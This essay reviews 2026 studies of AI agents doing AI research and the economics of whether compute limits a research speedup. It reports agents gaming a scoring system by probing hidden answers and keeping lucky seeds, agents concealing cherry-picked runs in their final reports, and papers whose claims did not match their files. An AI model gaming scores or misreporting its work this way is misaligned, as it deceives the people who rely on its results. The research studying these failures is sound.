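The starting code also mattered in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a test in which agents try to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy in the shortest time. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the fastest program, which takes 1.98 seconds, so the testers let them start from one that takes 2.59 seconds. An agent can therefore look much more capable when it starts from slow code than when it starts from code that others have already optimized.

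### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a more ambitious demonstration in which agents had to find a new method instead of tuning a program. Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked the agents to work out how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. The problem matters in AI safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

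The score is the share of a performance gap that a method recovers. If the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time after training on correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best recovered 23%. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents working in parallel recovered 97% within five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute and model access.

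The comparison somewhat favors the agents. Two people working eight hours a day would have worked about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The people also only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and combine methods. The models were small enough that each training run took less than two hours, so the agents got feedback quickly.

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and they exploited this. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model, and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out hidden answers by changing a single prediction and seeing whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

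The best method also worked on separate mathematics and coding data after some retuning. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The method depends on extracting the model's own judgments, and they suspect they did this poorly for the larger model, so the method may still work at that scale.

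People chose the problem and the scoring metric, and in the more successful version of the experiment the agents also started with assigned research directions. Wen and colleagues compared nine agents, each given a different, loosely described direction, with nine given none. The undirected agents soon converged on a few approaches, made slower progress and ended with a lower score. Agents did much worse with detailed ideas that Claude had written in advance than with loose directions, partly because many ideas that sounded principled did not work.

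Wen and colleagues suggest that such research may need diversity more than taste. This is plausible when a test takes two hours, since nine agents can try nine directions and see which works best, but much less plausible when testing each direction takes weeks on a large cluster.

A follow-up found less need for human direction. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Opus 4.8 reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in a model, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't improve the results. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, which is more encouraging than the Sonnet 4 result, though the gap to a leading commercial model is much wider.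 Chen and colleagues chose these behaviors partly because they already had public tests. For many other safety problems, someone would first have to invent a test.

### How deep the winning ideas are

A high score doesn't show whether an agent had a new idea or applied known ones thoroughly. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined this using the nanoGPT speedrun, the contest to train a small language model quickly. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of 31 times. A METR researcher sorted the records by how non-obvious the idea was, with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent:

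- **Shallow:** upgrading a software library or tuning a hyperparameter.
- **Moderate:** adapting a technique in a way that takes expertise.
- **Deep:** a new idea, or a surprising use of one from another area.
- **Breakthrough:** new research that others adopted widely, such as the optimizer Muon.

Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster, out of a total speedup of 31 times. Successive speedups multiply, so the deeper ideas made training a further 31/21, or about 1.5, times faster, not 10 times. The contest's total speedup amounts to about five doublings, of which shallow and moderate ideas account for 4.4.

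This seems to favor agents, which are good at applying known techniques. But the contest doesn't measure how useful an idea is elsewhere. Muon later helped train large models such as Kimi K2, and a faster version of a library doesn't have that kind of value. There are also fewer known techniques left to try as the contest goes on. Only one of the first 20 records used an idea that originated in the contest, compared with a third of the later ones. Prime Intellect found in its own speedrun experiments that agents were good at combining methods but needed new human records to keep improving.

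Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four ideas shallow or moderate, though one agent discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting for months. Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. If a fifth of human records were deep, four chosen at random would all be shallow or moderate 41% of the time. METR also doesn't know how much people guided these agents or how many attempts failed. In a later note, METR (2026) warns that reports of AI contributions to such problems are biased toward successes.

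### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open-ended research using a method they call shadow evaluation. They took questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers, and the papers' authors graded the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tabular data no longer resembles what the model was designed for.

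Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credits, additional GPU credits, and full web access. It could send drafts to several AI reviewers. The goal was a paper good enough for a leading conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for clearer writing. Before seeing any results, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

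The papers were poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but the experiments were badly designed and the conclusions didn't follow from them. Kirgis and colleagues identified five failures in the logs.

**Poor judgment of quality.** The agents tested their hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and treated the results as decisive. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could, which one human author called "a huge leap".

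**The agents responded uncreatively to problems.** When a reviewer criticized the design of an experiment, they added caveats and narrowed their claims but rarely designed a better experiment. David Africa, one of the graders, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded them.

**Failure to start over.** The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It then spent the rest of the project, more than 100 hours, on a paper about why they had failed. It could have started a fresh copy of itself with no record of the failed attempts, and it often used fresh copies for other jobs.

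**Both agents used their resources poorly.** Each left more than half of its model credits unspent, and one declared the project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

**The agents forgot instructions.** They acknowledged rules about exploration time and paper length, then broke them. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have led to automatic rejection.

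Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the main agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments, and the agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Assistants working under them misreported results five times, but the main agents caught every case.

### Criticism that the agents did not use

The AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewers never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. In principle, an agent could use such criticism in place of the missing score, and a company could train models on it. But since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the reviewers recognized bad work or would have rejected any paper.

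Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence about one of these reviewers, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. They had it review 200 human papers from a 2025 conference. By their reading of its reviews, it favored accepting 76% of the papers that the conference had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected. The conference accepted about 32% of submissions. Among papers the AI reviewer favors, the accepted share would therefore be

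0.32 × 0.76 / (0.32 × 0.76 + 0.68 × 0.52) = 41%.

A recommendation from this reviewer raises the chance of acceptance only from 32% to 41%. Both agents in the shadow evaluations gave too much weight to this reviewer's favorable reviews of their early drafts, even though the stricter reviewers had been much more accurate. When reviewers disagree, an agent still needs some judgment of its own to decide which to trust.

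### Rediscovering a published method

InnovationEval, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, combines an open search for ideas with a measurable result. Agents must invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Their results are compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to beat a strong existing method.

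Fable 5 found no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar running times and counted only the part of the method that followed the rules, the figure fell to 15%. The part that followed the rules also seems to have come from methods the model had already learned.

Both agents inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them at all. Readers of the reports would have had to check the logs to learn that neither agent had discovered much.

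The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper during training, so Epoch AI unintentionally tested whether they could implement the idea without having to come up with it. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of SDPO and got the highest score of any model, but still did worse than the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, got several bad results and gave up. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

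So the agents needed more than the idea. Agents that can write and run any code they like may still fail to make a method work, because they have to find the settings and details it depends on. The method was known to work, so Fable 5.1's bad results must have come from the implementation, the settings or bad luck. Fable 5.1 apparently took them as evidence against the method, and it gave up.

### Whether more compute would help

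Agents might do better if they could run larger experiments. Zhang and colleagues tested this in ResearchArena, in which three coding agents wrote 117 papers on 13 computer science topics. Claude Code ran on Opus 4.6, Codex on GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code on Kimi K2.5. For each paper, the agent chose its own idea, ran the experiments and wrote the text, at an average cost of about $9 per paper.

An AI reviewer that saw only the finished papers gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the average human submission to the 2025 conference. Scores fell when reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, and Claude Code's dropped by 0.85 points. Zhang and colleagues checked the papers by hand and judged none good enough for a leading conference. Half had experiments too limited to support their conclusions, using, for example, a single small dataset or one random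 seed. The reported results or methods didn't match the files in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's.

Zhang and colleagues then had Codex repeat the eight topics that needed GPUs on much faster chips. Its average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. Each average covers 24 papers, three per topic. If the standard deviation between papers is about 0.85, as it was for Codex under the first reviewer, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.5. The drop could easily be chance, but the faster chips probably didn't raise the score by more than about 0.2, far less than the 1.5 points Codex needed to reach the usual acceptance score of 6.

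This means that these agents did not know how to use more compute, which fits the unspent budgets in the shadow evaluations. More compute would still help a researcher who has already designed a good experiment and is waiting for GPUs.

EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes a more recent study, in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories examined 135 papers by nine AI agents. They found integrity defects in 114, and none of the papers met all the criteria that scientists had set. Only three of the agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review.

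### Objections to the open-ended tests

Two papers are a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators beforehand how likely a paper was to earn at least a weak acceptance, and the median answer was 30%. If each paper had that chance, both would still fail 49% of the time, so the grades alone hardly contradict the forecast. The logs are better evidence because they show the same mistakes repeated over several days of work.

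The graders might also have been harsher because they knew that an AI system had written the papers and because they had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team already doubted that AI systems would soon improve themselves without human help. But bias can't explain the broken page limits or the unspent budgets, and the stricter AI reviewers also rejected the papers. A less skeptical team might have labeled the failures differently. Some of the collaborators blamed faulty reasoning instead of a lack of creativity.

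Neither test shows how often people would succeed. The agents had to match work that people had already found worth writing up, and nobody counted the human projects that led nowhere. Suppose a competent team with 3,000 GPU-hours would find something as good as SDPO one time in ten. Two such teams would both fail 81% of the time. The agents' failure to find a method is therefore weaker evidence against them than their misleading reports or their trouble with a method they already knew.

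The software around the model could also have limited the agents, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, a coding agent made by the same company. They saw most of the same failures. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had almost nothing left for its most promising approach. It did use real data, where the first agent had mostly used artificial changes. Kirgis and colleagues also asked Fable 5 to improve the software based on logs from earlier trials, but the model made sweeping changes in response to single examples.

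Stronger models have come out since then. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5 as the researcher, and they say Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Those limits may also have lowered Fable 5's InnovationEval score, but they can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's. In trial runs of the shadow evaluations without extra reasoning, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers, although it made the same basic mistakes. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), suggests that results from the summer may already understate what agents can do.

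There is little evidence on the newest models, but it supports the same conclusion. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports on a November test by the startup Synthetic Sciences, in which agents have 12 hours to work on each of 25 machine learning problems. The agents don't see the scoring method, so they have to devise their own measures of progress. Fable 5.2 did best, with an average of 0.523, and none of the five models reached the startup's threshold for high performance on any problem. The startup chose that threshold itself, and Radar Digital gives no human scores for comparison. Still, the result agrees with TasteVal, where hiding the score seemed to make models much less efficient.

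### Which failures look temporary

A failure probably reflects the limits of present models if people avoid it under similar conditions. If it would also affect the perfect researcher imagined in the first section, better models won't remove it.

| Failure | Difficulty behind it | Limit of present models? |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of budgets and instructions | Managing a long task | Yes |
| Rejecting ideas after tiny tests | Telling an effect from noise | Yes |
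| Reporting lucky runs or false results | Telling an effect from noise, and honesty | Mostly |
| Giving up on a method known to work | Telling a bug from a bad idea | Mostly |
| Staying with a failing approach | Choosing the next experiment | Probably |
| Finding no new method | Predicting which idea will work | Partly |
| Misjudging whether a result is worth publishing | Choosing a question | Unclear |
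| Gains that disappear in a production model | Replacing large experiments with small ones | No |

The first failure has nothing to do with research, because any competent assistant can keep track of time and a page limit, and software could enforce both. The two models also failed in opposite ways. One spent too little and the other spent too fast, which suggests a lack of practice with long projects more than a permanent weakness.

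Tiny tests are also avoidable, since the agents had the money for larger ones and the way to calculate sample sizes is well known. Requiring a fixed number of seeds, or a final test on data the agent has never seen, removes much of the opportunity to report a lucky run. Honesty is harder to enforce with rules, because someone still has to compare the report with the logs. If that takes as long as doing the work, handing over the project saves little time. Rates of false reporting ranged from 5% to 77% among three agents on the same tasks, so developers can evidently do a lot to reduce it.

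Telling a bug from a bad idea is hard for people too, but the SDPO researchers managed it. An agent could work as a careful engineer does, first reproducing a small result from the paper and then adding one part at a time. Staying with a failing approach also seems fixable, since the agents in the shadow evaluations had the time, money and critical reviews they needed to start again. However, there is no fixed rule for when to give up. Fable 5.1 gave up on a good method too early, while the agents in the shadow evaluations kept to poor ones too long. Simply telling agents to persist longer, or to give up sooner, would fix one problem and worsen the other.

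Finding a new method depends only partly on skill, because some good candidates fail for reasons that only a training run can reveal. More attempts help, as they did for the nine agents with assigned directions, if each attempt is quick and the score is hard to cheat.

It is least clear whether agents will learn to judge what is worth publishing. The AI reviewers found the main faults but listed them alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all about equal weight. Human experts knew which faults were fatal. Developers could train agents on such judgments, but they would need far more than two sets of reviews, and experts often disagree about better papers than these.

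The disappointing result with Sonnet 4 is different because it could have happened even if the agents had made no mistakes. Their method worked on a model with 4 billion parameters, but no amount of checking at that size could have guaranteed that it would work on a much larger model. Agents can add tests at intermediate sizes, as Chen and colleagues did, but someone still has to pay for the large run and wait for it to finish.

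## How far the remaining difficulties limit the speed of progress

A company that hands most of its engineering to AI agents still has to choose questions, pay for large runs and wait for them to finish. These difficulties could keep research near its present speed, or they could start to matter only once research is many times faster. The outcome depends largely on how well extra research labor can make up for a shortage of compute.

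### Labor and compute in one formula

Economists use a production function to describe how two inputs combine. Let L be research labor, counting people and AI agents together, let K be the compute available for experiments, and let Y be the speed of research, each measured so that today's value is 1. The constant-elasticity production function is

Y = [wL^r + (1 − w)K^r]^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/ε.

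The weight w measures labor's importance at the starting point. If w = 0.5, a 1% increase in labor initially makes research about 0.5% faster. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily one input can replace the other.

Two inputs are complements if their elasticity of substitution is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. Drivers and trucks are complements, because extra drivers are of little use without more trucks. With substitutes, enough of one input can largely replace the other. Labor substitutes for compute when an hour of thought makes a training run unnecessary, but complements it when the hour only produces another idea to test.

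If ε is below 1, r is negative, so L^r shrinks toward zero as labor grows. With compute fixed at 1, the speed of research then approaches a ceiling of (1 − w)^(1/r). At ε = 1 the formula becomes L^w × K^(1 − w), which has no ceiling. The table uses equal weights and fixed compute.

| Elasticity (ε) | Speed with 10 times the labor | Speed with 100 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
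| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | None |

At ε = 0.5 the formula reduces to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/L), which is Amdahl's law with half the work not sped up. Elasticities of 0.8 and 1 give similar speeds with ten times the labor, but only 0.8 implies a ceiling. A company's research could therefore speed up for quite a while without the company learning whether there is a ceiling.

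The ceiling depends on the weights too. If compute had a weight of 0.2, the ceiling would be 5 instead of 2 at ε = 0.5, and 625 instead of 16 at ε = 0.8. The formula also leaves out time. Doubling the number of GPUs doesn't halve the wait for runs that must follow one another.

### Davidson's case that compute binds late

The elasticity matters most to forecasts of a software intelligence explosion. In this feedback loop, AI systems improve AI software, the better software provides more and better AI researchers on the same chips, and progress keeps accelerating. Researchers at Epoch AI objected that a shortage of compute could stop the loop early. They cited a 2014 estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labor and capital in US manufacturing. If the same value applied to AI research, it would limit research to five or six times its present speed.

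*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) answers this objection. Estimates for other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, so the ceiling could be anywhere from about 2 to 100. Davidson thinks these estimates are weak evidence about AI research. Most of them measure effects over short periods, when a factory with extra workers still has its old machines and layout. Over longer periods, firms reorganize around whatever is plentiful, and the estimates are closer to 1. Automated researchers that think much faster than people might reorganize their work in days or weeks.

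The estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by only about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion could multiply labor by thousands. They measure the effect of adding workers but not of having better ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its top researcher instead of its median one.

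Davidson gives more weight to reasons specific to AI. More efficient algorithms let the same GPUs run more experiments. Researchers can also use extra labor to design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop bad ones early. A washing machine factory has no close counterpart to these options. AI can improve by several routes, and a shortage of compute halts progress only if it blocks them all. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and concludes that the elasticity most likely lies between 0.83 and 1.

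A skeptic can reply that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, which better algorithms don't increase. Davidson answers that this number has fallen over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. That is good evidence against a hard limit, but the number of researchers also grew a lot over the decade, which may have hidden a weaker limit.

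Davidson expects limited compute to have little effect until labor has grown perhaps a hundred-thousandfold. That seems somewhat optimistic. By the formula, a thousandfold increase in labor makes research 32 times faster at an elasticity of 1, but only about 10 times faster at 0.83, where the maximum speedup is 32 times. Compute would thus already make a threefold difference well below that maximum. Davidson's own forecast is cautious, with a 10% to 40% chance of an explosion that multiplies effective training compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) by at least 100,000 within a year, without new hardware.

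A commenter on the post objects to the formula itself, using the example of a world with today's GPUs but only one researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times slower than a normal person. Someone there could set both inputs to 1, choose a low elasticity, and conclude that billions of superhuman researchers would make progress only about four times faster than Bob. Real companies make progress far more than four times faster than Bob would, so equal weights must be wrong in Bob's world, and nobody has shown that they are right in ours.

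The commenter adds that compute for AI experiments has grown about a hundred-millionfold in 13 years, and labor at most about ten-thousandfold. If the two were strong complements that started in balance, labor should now be scarce and compute abundant. This counts against applying a low elasticity of substitution to raw compute, though less so if each useful experiment also needs far more compute than it did 13 years ago.

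Some methods help only at scale, such as the Transformer, whose lead over the LSTM grows with scale. These methods weaken Davidson's case for a software intelligence explosion, because part of their measured benefit came from growing training runs and would not appear if hardware stayed fixed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but considers the effect small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months and training runs don't grow much in that time. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

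### Estimating the elasticity from companies' spending

A company that minimizes its costs chooses a ratio of compute to labor proportional to (price of labor / price of compute)^ε. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to the price of labor. If ε = 0.5, the company buys about 1.4 times as much compute per researcher, so compute takes a smaller share of its budget. If ε = 2, it buys four times as much, and compute takes a larger share.

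A 2025 analysis applied this reasoning to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using up to ten years of data. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, but the companies hadn't shifted their spending toward labor. The resulting estimate of the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which would make labor and compute strong substitutes.

The same researchers then repeated the estimate, using the number of experiments as large as the companies' main training runs instead of raw compute. Such experiments had become more expensive, and the companies had spent a larger share of their budgets on compute, as one would expect if labor and experiments were complements. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the margin of error includes zero, which would mean that extra labor is useless without more large experiments. With equal weights on the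 two inputs, ten times the labor would make research 4.6 times faster under the first estimate and no faster if the elasticity were zero.

The researchers preferred the second estimate, though neither deserves much confidence. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always the same multiple of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption nearly determines the number of large experiments, which is a serious problem for the second estimate. AI companies also get some of their compute through partnerships and pay staff heavily in shares, so market prices may not reflect what they pay for compute or staff.

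### What the companies' figures measure

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain because it counts lines without considering their quality. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower, since developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

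The eightfold increase in code at Anthropic may still imply a substantial gain in productivity. In a July piece summarized in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase means coding agents alone have made the company's researchers more than twice as productive. As a rough illustration, if research output grew only with the cube root of the amount of code written, eight times the code would double research output.

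Some of the extra output is work nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic gained the fixes but didn't save four years of work, because it would not have had anyone spend that long on them.

OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where a workday is eight hours. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, OpenAI hasn't shown that this produces 3.1 times as much science. An agent's hour may be worth much more or much less than a person's. Of the tasks agents successfully completed that would take a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention.

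The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown significantly. People with more GPUs would run more experiments even without agents, and OpenAI doesn't say how much agents and compute each contributed.

If the median estimate at Anthropic were right and labor had effectively quadrupled while compute stayed fixed, the production function implies that research would be 1.6 times faster at an elasticity of 0.5, 1.9 times at 0.8 and 2 times at 1. Counting OpenAI's agent-hours as human hours gives 4.1 times the labor and nearly the same speeds. So even with accurate productivity figures, we could infer little about the elasticity at this stage.

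OpenAI also observed that when new security rules restricted work on its Astra models in August, the GPUs allocated to those models for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. Increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. This suggests that researchers had more experiments ready than GPUs to run them on, as one would expect when compute is scarce.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

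In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure the speed of research by the results it produced. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. Since October 2025, the index has risen about 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

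The estimated acceleration depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses, and 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check these judgments.

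METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, considers the compute used for experiments instead. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more GPUs, and Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this extra compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%. One version of the model makes the rate of progress proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles the rate, but doubling labor alone raises it by only about 46%. AI could still get indirect credit for the extra GPUs, but Anthropic would have gained much less without them.

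The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that coding agents explain the acceleration. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025, possibly because the company adopted the kind of large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI was already using. METR also thinks factors other than AI assistance probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

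The acceleration may also be narrower than it appears from a single index. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of its four measures accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models. The fourth, based on unusual machine learning tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions.

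### Discoveries outside the companies

If AI were making research much faster everywhere, discoveries should be appearing faster too. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) compares public records from before and after January 2026.

Security research accelerated most. By late June, people had reported 36 vulnerabilities in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, compared with 9 in all of 2025. The number reported in OpenSSL, a library for encrypting connections, rose from 6 to 39 by early August. Many of the new vulnerabilities may matter less, since the number that attackers are known to have used rose far less.

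In mathematics, METR saw some acceleration but found it difficult to measure. New papers in combinatorics rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, and AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists. Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to one of these, the Jacobian conjecture. METR considers the three solutions only weak evidence of acceleration.

Optimization is the area closest to machine learning research. METR examined seven optimization records, including the nanoGPT speedrun, the race to train an image classifier quickly, the chess program Stockfish and the best known bound for multiplying large matrices. None clearly improved faster than before, although AI contributed to some speedrun records.

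METR suggests that people may have spent more on AI in some fields than others, that language models may suit some problems better than others, that AI companies may keep their discoveries secret, and that some of the data may be poor. Spending probably matters for security, where Anthropic alone pledged up to $100 million in model credits to find and fix vulnerabilities.

Easy checking can't fully explain why progress is faster in some areas than in others. A speedrun has an automatic score, just as a working attack proves that a vulnerability exists. But people have been competing over the same speedruns for years, and each record leaves the next contestant with one fewer improvement to find, while a large codebase may contain hundreds of bugs that nobody has looked for. If the number of untried improvements also matters, a company's research may speed up more in areas that its staff have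 neglected than in those where they have already tried the obvious changes.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to reason and follow instructions. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's pretrained models on text from OpenAI's own code, which the models had not seen (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

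*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss across these models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown. Either effective compute has been growing much faster than it used to, or something about the earlier period was unusual.

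gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for the second explanation and criticizes METR for not including it. According to this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary research at once, and trained several larger models in quick succession on compute it already had. OpenAI's president described the model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research, which fits this account.

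The trend looks less dramatic if we average over the delay. At the fitted rates, the loss fell by about 0.07 from late 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.12 in the next nine months. The average over the whole period is about 0.047 a year, and the recent rate is about 3.3 times that. If OpenAI was only catching up, the decline should slow once the backlog of research is used up. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model has an even lower loss, so the decline hadn't yet stopped.

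The measurement also has problems. OpenAI's test set is small, and the company changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. If a new method produces 5% fewer tokens from the same text, an equally good model has about 5% more loss per token. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the early decline would look too slow and the later acceleration too large.

Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what companies improve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) publishes Anthropic's own loss curve but cautions that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that open-weight reasoning models would still have improved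 about half as fast as they did if their pretraining loss had stayed the same. The sevenfold figure therefore describes only one part of AI progress at one company over nine months.

### Incremental work and the tasks left over

Anthropic expects research to keep accelerating even if Claude never learns to choose problems well, because most progress is incremental work that Claude already does well. People would set the direction, which Anthropic estimates is a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude would do the rest.

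Some evidence suggests that incremental work accounts for much past progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public training methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Much of the improvement in data came from collecting more of the web and filtering it better, which sounds like the work Anthropic has in mind. But the comparison starts two years after the Transformer appeared, and the models were too small to show the full benefit of methods that work best at scale.

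OpenAI warns that as automation advances, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which people spend 5 choosing directions. If agents make everything else ten times faster, the project takes 14.5 hours, and choosing takes up about a third of that time. If they make everything else a hundred times faster, the project takes about 6 hours, and choosing takes up 84%. Both companies can therefore be right, since Anthropic could speed up its research many times before human judgment became the main limit, but the total speedup in this example could not exceed twentyfold as long as people still needed the 5 hours.

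Anthropic has already faced a smaller version of this problem. Its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. People who direct ten times as many projects may also choose each one less carefully. If the share of projects that succeed falls from one in ten to one in twenty, ten times as many projects produce only five times as many successes.

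The share of work that needs human judgment may shrink, since the compute multiplier on tasks with a clear score has recently doubled every three months. Anthropic writes that large-scale progress depends mostly on the tools and resources that determine how many experiments a company can run and how fast. If so, compute could become the main limit before human judgment does.

### The comparison with mathematics

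Pachocki expects AI to bring a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027, like the recent one in mathematics. The comparison is reasonable in that an AI system in either field can generate many candidates and keep the few that work, but mathematics depends much less on compute. A mathematician can check a proof without training anything, and a computer can check every step if the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean. Labor therefore has a weight close to 1 in the production function for mathematics, so ten times the labor could bring nearly ten times the progress.

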